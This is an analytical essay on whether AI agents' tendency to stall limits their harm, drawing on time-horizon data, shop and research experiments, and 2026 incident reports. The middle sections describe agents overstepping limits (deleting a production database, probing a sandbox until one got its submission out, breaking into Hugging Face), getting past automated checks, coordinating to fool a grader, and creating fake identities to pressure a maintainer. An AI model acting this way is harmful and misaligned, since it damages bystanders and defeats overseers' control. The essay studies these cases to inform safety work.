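An agent can also fail because the researcher asked for something impossible or unclear, or because a tool broke. Naam raised his estimate for OpenAI to allow for such failures and says that this doesn't change his conclusions much. The adjustment makes sense for measuring a model's ability, but less sense for predicting how the shop agent will fare. "Keep growing the profits of my online shop" is a very ambiguous request, and the owner will judge the results without allowing for that.

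The largest correction is for how well the people being timed know the work. METR times skilled professionals who are new to a project, while an OpenAI researcher's task length is closer to the time an expert in that exact area would need. Naam acknowledges that forecasters expected such a difference, of up to tenfold. If it is tenfold, the unexplained gap shrinks from 33 times to about three at OpenAI and from 41 to about four at Google. The remaining gap equals six or seven months of progress at METR's growth rate. Naam considers it large, and he is right that it would keep widening if performance on real work improves more slowly than test results. But four months of data at one company are weak evidence for a lasting difference in growth rates.

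In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam had already argued against an imminent takeoff. His new data support premise 2, that today's agents break down early, at least if breaking down means failing to deliver what someone asked for. But they don't show what the agents did after failing. An agent that fails a four-hour task in the first ten minutes and then spends six hours building on the mistake gets the same score as one that gives up and says so.

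### How long people let agents run

Naam makes little use of figures from Anthropic because the company has not published comparable success rates. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) does report how long users let the company's coding agent, Claude Code, work in a single turn, which runs from a user's message until the agent stops. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes in October 2025.

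That growth was fairly smooth and didn't jump when Anthropic released a new model, which suggests that users' habits were changing along with the agents' abilities. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about a fifth of sessions, and experienced users in over two-fifths. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently moved from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong.

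A 45-minute turn is a measure of run time, and it is short compared with the ten-day Salesforce run. The comparison is a little unfair, since a harness can string together hundreds of turns without human input. Anthropic's numbers mostly describe how long people choose to leave an agent alone. That choice is itself a limit on delegation, and the limit loosens as users get comfortable, whether or not the model improves.

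### A shop that kept losing money

Few companies have put agents in charge of a real business. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payment. They called the agent Claudius and told it to make a profit and not run out of money. It chose the stock, set the prices, and talked to customers through Anthropic's workplace chat. Andon Labs staff did the physical work and, without telling Claudius, posed as its wholesalers.

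Claudius began with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) lists its mistakes. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It bought metal cubes after an employee asked for one as a joke, then sold them at a loss. It gave discounts to Anthropic staff, who were almost all of its customers. When someone pointed this out, it announced an end to the discounts but was offering them again within days.

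At the end of March, Claudius insisted that it had spoken to an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, then told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blazer and a tie. When people objected that it had no body, it sent alarmed messages to Anthropic's security staff. It eventually went back to selling snacks after deciding that the episode had been an April Fool's joke.

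Claudius kept trading, badly, after an episode as bizarre as the vending agent's appeal to the FBI. Its losses were small because the shop was small and because its customers and landlord were colleagues who found the mistakes funny. With a larger credit line, it could easily have bought more metal cubes. When premise 3, that agents fail harmlessly, turns out to be false, it is usually because the agent, like Claudius, stays in business and its judgment doesn't improve.

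The second phase went better. Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, opened shops in New York and London, and reported in December 2025 that weeks with a negative margin had largely disappeared. But the company had changed much more than the model. Claudius now had a customer database, a record of what it had paid for each item, and a web browser. It also had to follow procedures, such as checking a product's price and delivery time before making a quote. Anthropic thought the procedures had made a great difference.

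Adding a second agent, Seymour Cash, helped less. It acted as chief executive and was supposed to keep Claudius disciplined, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about eternity. Since both ran on similar models, Seymour Cash tended to share Claudius's weaknesses, much as copies of one model vote for the same wrong answer.

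Anthropic and Andon Labs also set up an AI-run vending machine in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, where customers tried harder to break it than those in Anthropic's offices had. Reporters persuaded the agent to give its stock away, and it bought a PlayStation for promotional purposes. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Stern, 2025) reports a loss of hundreds of dollars. So the improvement in Anthropic's offices depended partly on who was shopping there. An agent that anyone can talk out of its goal is unlikely to act as an unbounded optimizer, but it is also a poor choice for managing someone's money.

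### Raising money and answering questions

The AI Village, a project of the nonprofit Sage, gave agents open-ended goals and let the public watch. In April 2025, it gave four agents their own computers and a shared group chat, and asked them to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could. The agents ran for a few hours a day and had raised about $2,000 after a month. Viewers could talk to them in the chat, and human donors supplied all the money, so the total reflects the project's novelty as well as the agents' skill. One agent, which used GPT-4o, kept pausing itself for no clear reason until the organizers replaced it.

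A later group of agents, using newer models, organized a gathering in a San Francisco park. About two dozen people came, and a human volunteer hosted it. Newer models were better at operating a computer and finishing what they started, but this also meant their errors reached more people. Over two weeks in late 2025, several Claude models wrote some 300 emails to charities and journalists, most of which contained false claims. Most never arrived because the agents had invented the addresses, and an agent with the same judgment but a working contact list would have done more harm.

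The clearest case of agents giving up is an experiment described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, in which agents tried to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars for models and computing. The papers' original authors reviewed what the agents had written and rejected both attempts.

Both runs ended with hours left and less than half of the model budget spent, although the agents could see what remained and were encouraged to use it. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course after that. They had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but abandoned these after trying them on poor or synthetic data. When automated reviews found problems, the agents added caveats to their results and carried on as before.

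Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they came from an AI and may have preferred their own approaches. The early finish is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the papers. Omohundro's optimizer would have spent the remaining money on improving the result. These agents seem to have considered the assignment done once they had a paper to hand in, much as the shop agent might send the owner a growth plan and wait for a reply. This record fits the self-limiting argument better than any other here.

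### Long jobs with a finish line

Agents have done far better on long jobs in which a program could check their work. An example from July 2026 is the port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript outside a web browser, to the programming language Rust in 11 days. Porting means rewriting a program in another language so that it behaves as before. The old version is therefore a complete specification, so nobody has to decide what the new one should do. Automatic tests show which parts don't yet match the old version, and the job is finished when they all do.

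Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* reports that Google's agents are helping to move large programs, some with more than 800,000 lines of code, from the older languages C and C++ to Rust. "Helping" could mean anything from drafting single functions to doing nearly all of the work, so the size of the programs is weak evidence about how long any agent worked unaided.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described such a run more fully in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026). Over about two weeks, 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code people write into instructions a computer can execute. It had 100,000 lines of code and could compile the Linux operating system. The run took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost about $20,000.

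The harness used a simple loop to start a new session whenever one ended. Each new session read the notes and code that earlier sessions had left. An agent claimed a task by writing a small file, so that no two agents would do the same work. One agent accidentally shut down the loop it was running in, ending its own run. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests, because the agents would work to pass them even if they were faulty, and so would solve the wrong problem.

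His account also describes the agents getting stuck. Compiling Linux is one enormous job, so all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini got them moving again by using an existing compiler for most of the files and the new one for the rest. This showed which files caused trouble and gave each agent a different problem to solve. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, and he thought the project was close to the limit of what the model could do. The agents did a great deal of work without supervision, but a person had noticed that they were making no progress and reorganised the work.

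Agents playing the video game Minecraft needed less help of that sort. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention*, four Gemini 4 Argon agents started in a randomly generated world and had to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The Google team gave them no roles or strategy, only a chat channel, a shared memory and a standard library for controlling a player. The agents divided the work themselves, with one making tools and another gathering food, and they warned each other of dangers. They won after 27 hours, and the run cost $810 at Google's list price.

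On the way, the agents died 605 times, or about once every 11 minutes for each agent. A dead player in Minecraft returns to the game and may have to recover lost equipment, so each death lost them time and supplies but never ended the run. As in the earlier calculation about recovery, frequent errors need not end a long job if the agent can always recover. The Google team says that winning required a coherent plan over thousands of dependent steps. That seems fair, but mistakes in the game were also forgivable and success was unmistakable, neither of which can be assumed when running a shop.

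An automatic score can also keep agents working on a problem that has no natural end. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, the training contest that METR also used. Each attempt produces a number that shows whether it worked. Some runs lasted eight days, though run length alone doesn't show how much of that time was useful.

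### Where the persistence comes from

The research agents stopped with money left, while Google's agents kept playing Minecraft after 605 deaths. Both groups had enough time and enough computing for several agents, so the difference in their tasks probably explains much of the contrast. The Minecraft agents could clearly tell whether the dragon was dead, whereas the research agents had to judge whether their own papers were good enough, and they judged badly.

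A harness could have prevented the early finish, for instance by starting new sessions until the budget ran out, as Carlini's loop did. But it couldn't have identified which abandoned idea deserved another try, and on the evidence of these two papers, more run time might well have produced more caveats. A harness can keep an agent working and restore what it has forgotten, but it needs a test or a person to keep the work useful, so it is misleading to say that a harness simply makes an agent persistent.

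The shop does have something like a test, because the software can read the profit every evening. It is a much worse test than Carlini's, since profit rises and falls for reasons unrelated to the agent's decisions and leaves out things the owner cares about, such as whether customers got the refunds they were due. Someone could still build an agent now that reads the profit, tries a change, keeps it if profit rises, and repeats this indefinitely. Such an agent would pursue higher profit as persistently as the coding agents pursue their goals.

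For now, people make up for much of this. They answer the agents' questions, throw out bad results, and notice when an agent is pursuing the wrong goal, so an owner who removes them to save time loses restraint as well as help. Companies can partly replace these people by monitoring agents remotely, which they do by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. But Kahn quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing in September that the ability to rely on this monitoring is "progressively diminishing", and reports that the newest models can complete some complex tasks without writing any reasoning.

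## Reports of agents that exceeded their task

In 2026, AI companies and a British government institute published accounts of agents that did far more than anyone had asked. They bear on premise 1, that the classic kind of harm requires long, coherent pursuit of one objective, and on premise 3, that agents that break down either stop or fail harmlessly. Some agents did damage in a single step, and others because they kept trying.

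### Nine seconds

In April 2026, an AI agent doing a routine job deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, the agent found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the company's cloud provider. The volume held both the live data and the recent backups.

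TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the agent deleted PocketOS's database with one command in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), though PocketOS eventually got the data back. The agent had used an access token that the company didn't know allowed deletions. Some of the details come from the agent's own explanation, which The Verge advises readers to treat with caution.

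An agent that stalled after ten seconds could have done all of this. The accident doesn't refute premise 1, because the agent wasn't gathering resources for a larger plan. But stalling protects a user only from harm that takes longer than the agent lasts. To avoid a similar accident, the shop owner would need to keep a backup where the agent can't reach it and deny the agent permission to delete the customer list.

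### A rejected contribution

A case from February 2026 is more like the shop because the agent had a standing goal. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a charting library for the Python programming language. An account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, proposed a minor speed improvement, and he turned it down. Willison (2026) saw signs that the account belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source harness. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

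The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh's follow-up post, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, the operator called the agent a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. The operator gave the agent its own accounts and switched it between models from several companies so that no company could see everything it was doing. After the attack on Shambaugh appeared, the operator left the agent running for six more days and didn't explain why.

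The post may have been an attempt to get round the person blocking the agent's contribution, or an imitation of the way people argue about gatekeepers online. We can't tell which from a single post, but neither explanation requires much persistence. The case counts against premise 3 because the agent harmed a bystander and then carried on, although its operator could have switched it off. We know how much the operator steered it only from the operator's own account. Press coverage of the case also needs care. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh complained that Ars Technica had printed quotations he never gave, and the outlet admitted that AI had fabricated them.

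### Models that no longer give up

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the clearest account of persistence causing problems. It describes a model that OpenAI had trained to work autonomously for very long periods. The model had disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. When staff began using it for other work, it behaved in ways that the company's tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access.

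One incident involved the NanoGPT speedrun, the public training contest that METR and Prime Intellect also used. The model found a real improvement. Staff had told it to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but it tried to follow the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub. A sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the model away from outside systems, blocked the submission. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and submitted its results. Earlier models had given up on that part of the job.

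Both sides of the delegation debate can use this incident. The earlier models behaved as the self-limiting argument predicts, and their lack of persistence kept the results inside the company. That protection was gone with the new model, but the new model may also have been better at finding weaknesses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of persistence. The model had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one; it didn't invent a goal of its own. The consequences were mild but permanent. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it.

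In another incident, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted for the same problem. An automatic check blocked the attempt, but the model found a way past it. The model told the user what it was doing. OpenAI concluded that a safeguard that approves or blocks individual actions isn't enough for such a model, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to an outcome that nobody would have approved.

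OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. An agent can forget a restriction and keep its goal, because the restriction may appear only once, at the start, while the agent sees signs of the goal throughout its work. If the shop agent remembers "grow the profits" but forgets "never spend more than $200 a week on advertising", it becomes less limited than before. The self-limiting argument assumes instead that an agent that forgets things loses track of its goal and stalls.

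OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. When the company replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, some searches had frozen, and the model issued a command to end every process it had permission to end. The command timed out before it ran, so the mild outcome was partly luck. OpenAI restored limited access and reported on 20 July 2026 that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

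### The attack on Hugging Face

Earlier that month, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model running under reduced safeguards. METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, wrote the fullest account of what the agents did, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

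In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code. The task was bounded, and the instructions ruled out other methods. But ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into in the specified way, a flaw they did not intend. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for others in a shared internal system. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of these agents went on to take part in the attack.

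*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by the Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), reports that within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on any task. They could work out the hidden code without breaking into anything, and METR believes that submitting it would have earned full marks. The agents held back because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly inferred that a grader would check how they had obtained the code. OpenAI wasn't running this check, but the agents spent the following days trying to fool it.

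Like Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips, the ExploitGym agents couldn't be certain that they had done enough, so more resources remained useful. They sought Hugging Face's private data because it might show how the grader worked. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shared them on the board. On 11 July, a little over two days after the first message, agents broke in, and hundreds abandoned other projects to join.

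METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to understand the grader rather than to steal answers. It used AI agents to label the motives of 100 participants that joined around the busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the grader, 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts, and 66 in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure more generally. The labels overlap, and METR did not have time to check them in detail. The 66 are the most relevant to the classic scenario, because access that might be useful later is a standard instrumental goal.

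Many agents knew that the attack was outside their assignment. METR later found reasoning such as "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," although Fortune (2026) had suggested in July that the models might not have considered what they did cheating. A few agents held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. METR found that such scruples rarely changed what agents did, and it found no agent that tried to alert a person.

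### Persistence without a persistent agent

The message board helped these agents' work persist, as a harness did in the ten-day Salesforce run. About ten hours after the board started, its founder sent its notes to a new agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. This successor organized hundreds of other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the successor's assignments. Some agents with little budget left ended or endangered their own runs to gather information that only the others could use. Another agent reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational," although it still had a large budget.

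Omohundro's chess robot acts to stay plugged in, and these agents did nearly the opposite. The project outlasted them because other agents could continue it, so each agent's lifespan would understate how long the group could pursue a goal. The group also survived losing its records. OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board on 6 July while investigating an outage, and agents in the next batch built a new one within a day of starting.

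The agents made many mistakes. They crashed their own runs, predicted events that never happened and undid each other's work. By 13 July they still hadn't found the general method they wanted for fooling the grader. But their errors didn't accumulate until the work stalled, because agents that crashed served as a warning to the rest. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all eleven of the attack's leading coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

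Other agents later broke further into OpenAI's own systems, which METR did not examine. OpenAI chose the dates for the investigation and could remove confidential information from the report. The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and over a thousand very long records to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. The same model powered about 5% of the agents involved, and METR says it can't rule out that the analysis was misleading. The counts of participating agents are therefore more reliable than the account of their motives.

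The behavior emerged more than two months before the attack, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. People had the means to stop the agents well before the agents reached any limit of their own.

### Pressure on a real maintainer

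Two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, also had an incident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to test the limits of the models' abilities. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions in total against real people and organizations.

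Most of these actions were part of one sustained attempt by an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Like the agent that attacked Shambaugh, it needed a person's approval, but here it is much clearer how deceiving that person would help complete the task.

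An agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents, along with accounts and instructions for using them, which later agents found and used. The activity ran from 25 to 28 July, when AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped every run within an hour. The maintainer had already refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

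AISI names persistence as one cause, because the agent kept looking for ways to succeed and some of them involved deceiving people. Mistakes in the setup also led agents in some runs to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But an agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had what it needed to succeed honestly, so impossible tasks don't fully explain the behavior. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and it is still unsure when the agent understood that its targets were real.

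AISI warns that such behavior could become more common as models grow more capable and accessible, though it found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

### Bounded tasks that never end

The table compares the five cases with enough detail.

| Case | Goal | User's intent | How long the agent ran | What ended it | Resources for later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Bounded | Good faith | Nine seconds for the deletion | The deletion was complete | None reported |
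| matplotlib | Open-ended | An experiment, with no known harmful aim | At least six days after the post | Apparently its operator | None reported |
| OpenAI speedrun | A score to improve, then one submission | Good-faith test | An hour to get past the block | The model made its submission | None reported |
| Hugging Face | Bounded, often impossible | Hacking test with reduced safeguards | Up to several days | A mass shutdown, then loss of access | Credentials, access and shared tools |
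| AISI | Bounded, sometimes apparently impossible | Hacking test with filters off | Up to about three days | Security staff | Accounts left for other agents |

The agents that gathered resources for later use had bounded goals, although the theory leads us to expect this behavior mainly from agents with open-ended goals. They may have done so because they couldn't reach their goals. An agent with an impossible task never finishes, so more access stays useful to it until its budget runs out. Giving agents tasks with a clear end is therefore a weaker precaution than it looks, unless someone has also checked that the agents can reach that end by permitted means.

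The comparison is also somewhat reassuring for the shop owner. An agent told to keep growing profits nearly always has an honest next step, such as taking better photos of the kettles, while the ExploitGym agents with impossible tasks had none. If agents turn to forbidden methods because they are stuck, "double sales by Friday" may be more dangerous than "keep growing the profits", even though it has a deadline. But the simulated shopkeepers that formed cartels had plenty of honest options, so being stuck can't be the only cause.

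Supporters of the self-limiting argument can point out that in the two most serious cases hacking was the assignment and the usual safeguards were off. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the protections in the company's public products would have detected the attack. The agents also seem to have been aiming for a passing score, and there is no evidence that they would have had any use for Hugging Face after getting it. Training on runs that last days at most might well teach a model to pursue the nearest reward rather than build up power over years.

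But the agents acquired credentials and allies without any such long-term ambition. Bostrom's thesis predicts this, because it covers almost any final goal, including passing a test. On premise 1, the cases show that the pursuit doesn't have to be very long. A group of agents went from a first message to breaking into another company in about two days, far less time than the Salesforce agent spent reproducing one published result. The cases were still far from the classic scenario, in which nobody can stop the optimizer. A shutdown, a few revoked credentials and an attentive maintainer were enough to stop the agents.

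### Counting what goes wrong

Case reports can't show how often agents behave like this, and they are biased in both directions. An agent that gives up when blocked isn't newsworthy, so published cases leave out most of the failures that fit premise 3. They also leave out misconduct that nobody notices. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for behavior it may have missed.

AISI's incidents can be expressed as rates because the total number of runs is known. Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs combined, but even if those runs were independent and the models equally prone to misconduct, the true rate could be as high as about 7%. The runs of Mythos 5 were not fully independent, because later agents used what earlier ones had left behind. None of these rates applies to an ordinary shop, because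 AISI had removed filters that public users can't remove.

The Hugging Face figures are even harder to turn into a rate. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most 6% used the message board. Yet METR found that 533 agents were already established on the board when the attack began, and over 90% of them joined in. An agent's chance of taking part therefore depended heavily on whether it had been in contact with the others, which an average over all the agents would hide. For the same reason, many uneventful tests of isolated agents would be weak evidence of what happens after one of them finds a way to communicate.

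Counts also don't show how far the agents might have gone. In an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, an investigator calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs taught them the behavior. Both questions were outside the scope METR had agreed with OpenAI.

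## Forecasts of when the limit will disappear

Premise 4 holds that agents will keep stalling for long enough to matter. A rough way to test it is to pick a task length that seems uncomfortably long, see how far today's agents are from it, and assume that their time horizon keeps doubling at its recent rate. A horizon of *h* hours that doubles every *D* months reaches *H* hours after

*D* × log₂(*H*/*h*) months.

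### How far away is a month of work?

Suppose the target is 167 hours, or one working month. A month is long enough for a plan with several stages, and METR used the same target in 2025, though no particular danger begins at that length. METR projected that AI systems could do many month-long software tasks within five years, if the trend continued and applied to real software work. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour time horizon is the starting point and the horizon doubles every seven months, it reaches the target in the middle of 2029. Many readers thought the study confirmed that AI would replace most workers within five years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected that the study offered little evidence about when that would happen, except against the most aggressive forecasts.

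The horizon has since grown faster than the seven-month trend, so the same calculation now gives earlier dates. The newest starting point comes from METR's November update. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably at the usual 50% success rate. The table also includes Claude Mythos Preview's two horizons from the spring and Naam's adjusted figure for real tasks at OpenAI. Kinniment and colleagues measured the 3.6-month doubling time. The dates are all extrapolations rather than findings.

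| Starting point | Doublings to 167 hours | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (September 2026) | 2.1 | 7 months: April 2027 | 14 months: November 2027 |
| 16 hours at 50% success (spring 2026) | 3.4 | 12 months: spring 2027 | 24 months: spring 2028 |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success (spring 2026) | 5.8 | 21 months: around the end of 2027 | 40 months: summer 2029 |
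| 16 minutes at 80% success, on real tasks (October 2026) | 9.3 | 33 months: mid-2029 | 65 months: early 2032 |

The choice of starting point matters at least as much as the trend. At the faster rate, using the bottom row instead of the top one delays the forecast date by more than two years, while switching to the slower rate delays the top row's date by only seven months. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes another 3.6 doublings in every row, which adds 13 months at the faster rate and 25 at the slower one.

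Even a single row is less certain than it looks. In January METR increased its stock of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, still a small number, and METR (2026) warned in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as fewer tasks remained that models could not complete. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, for example, lay between 5 and 66 hours. Those limits are 3.7 doublings apart, or 13 months at the faster rate, which is longer than the wait in the second row.

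The bottom row has a different problem, because it combines OpenAI's starting point with METR's growth rate. OpenAI's own growth rate depends on the success rate used. On the curve fitted earlier to its figures, the 80% horizon rose from 13 to 16 minutes between March and October. At that rate, it would reach a month of work in about 18 years, though rounding in the published percentages allows anything from about five years to never. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months and would reach a month in mid-2029. The 20% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed one time in five, grew fastest and would reach a month in the summer of 2027, but it is already longer than the tasks OpenAI reported on.

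An employer who wants a reliable agent and an owner who is counting on the agent to stall could therefore use the same company's data and get dates 17 years apart. The owner needs the earlier date. If other protections take two years to put in place, they will arrive in late 2028, after five of the eight dates in the table.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

These calculations assume a steady doubling time, which would shorten if AI sped up AI research. METR has looked for signs of this inside Anthropic, where its researchers worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with access to test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing, and about 15 interviews with staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October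 2025, though METR said the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

The main evidence it could publish was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026) reports that the company's score had been rising by about 15 points a year, then rose by about 29 a year from October 2025, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR tried other assumptions about how hard the tests were, this ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

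A doubled pace would make the times in the table much shorter. Naam's rule of thumb is that five index points equal one doubling. By that rule, 15 points a year means a doubling every four months, and 29 points a year means one about every two months, if Anthropic's points are comparable. At the faster pace, the third row would need 12 months instead of 21.

There is less sign of this at OpenAI. Progress on its internal version of the index has run at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. That is a doubling every 3.7 months by the same rule of thumb, almost exactly METR's public trend. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone fit a one-off jump at Claude Mythos followed by the old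 rate of progress, but that the unreleased models, which outsiders can't test, rule this out.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up by October, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but Anthropic removed the supporting evidence from the public version. The terms of the investigation let Anthropic redact anything, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that explaining what drove the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

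KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models. METR's judgment is therefore more credible than Anthropic's own, but the public still has to take most of it on trust.

In Naam's summary, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration, which leaves open how much AI contributed. This needn't contradict METR, which ruled out only training compute, because a company can also hire more researchers, run more experiments and buy more data. A speed-up that Anthropic bought will last only as long as it can keep increasing its spending, whereas one that comes from AI could sustain itself, because each improved model would help to build the next.

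In informal polls on Anthropic's chat system, staff who used its most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast, so if everyone really were 12 times as productive, something else must have been holding the company back.

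METR also acknowledged that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had raised the first concern in April. It found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined, all three of which were weighted towards programming and mathematics. Progress had not sped up on the fourth, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, although Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

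### Dates from 2027 to 2050

METR's findings immediately affected the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development. The group had been moving its dates earlier all year. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one member, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. Such a coder would be so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

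The November forecast was for a bigger milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. The group defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all its contributors think this will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also put the chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the superhuman researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

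The biggest reason for the change was METR's report. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Crediting AI with 80% of the 90% speedup gives about the same figure (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Using the low end of METR's range and crediting AI with only half of the gain gives 1.15, which would be no cause for alarm. Under the group's most aggressive model, from August, the chance of reaching 1.7 by November was less than 4%.

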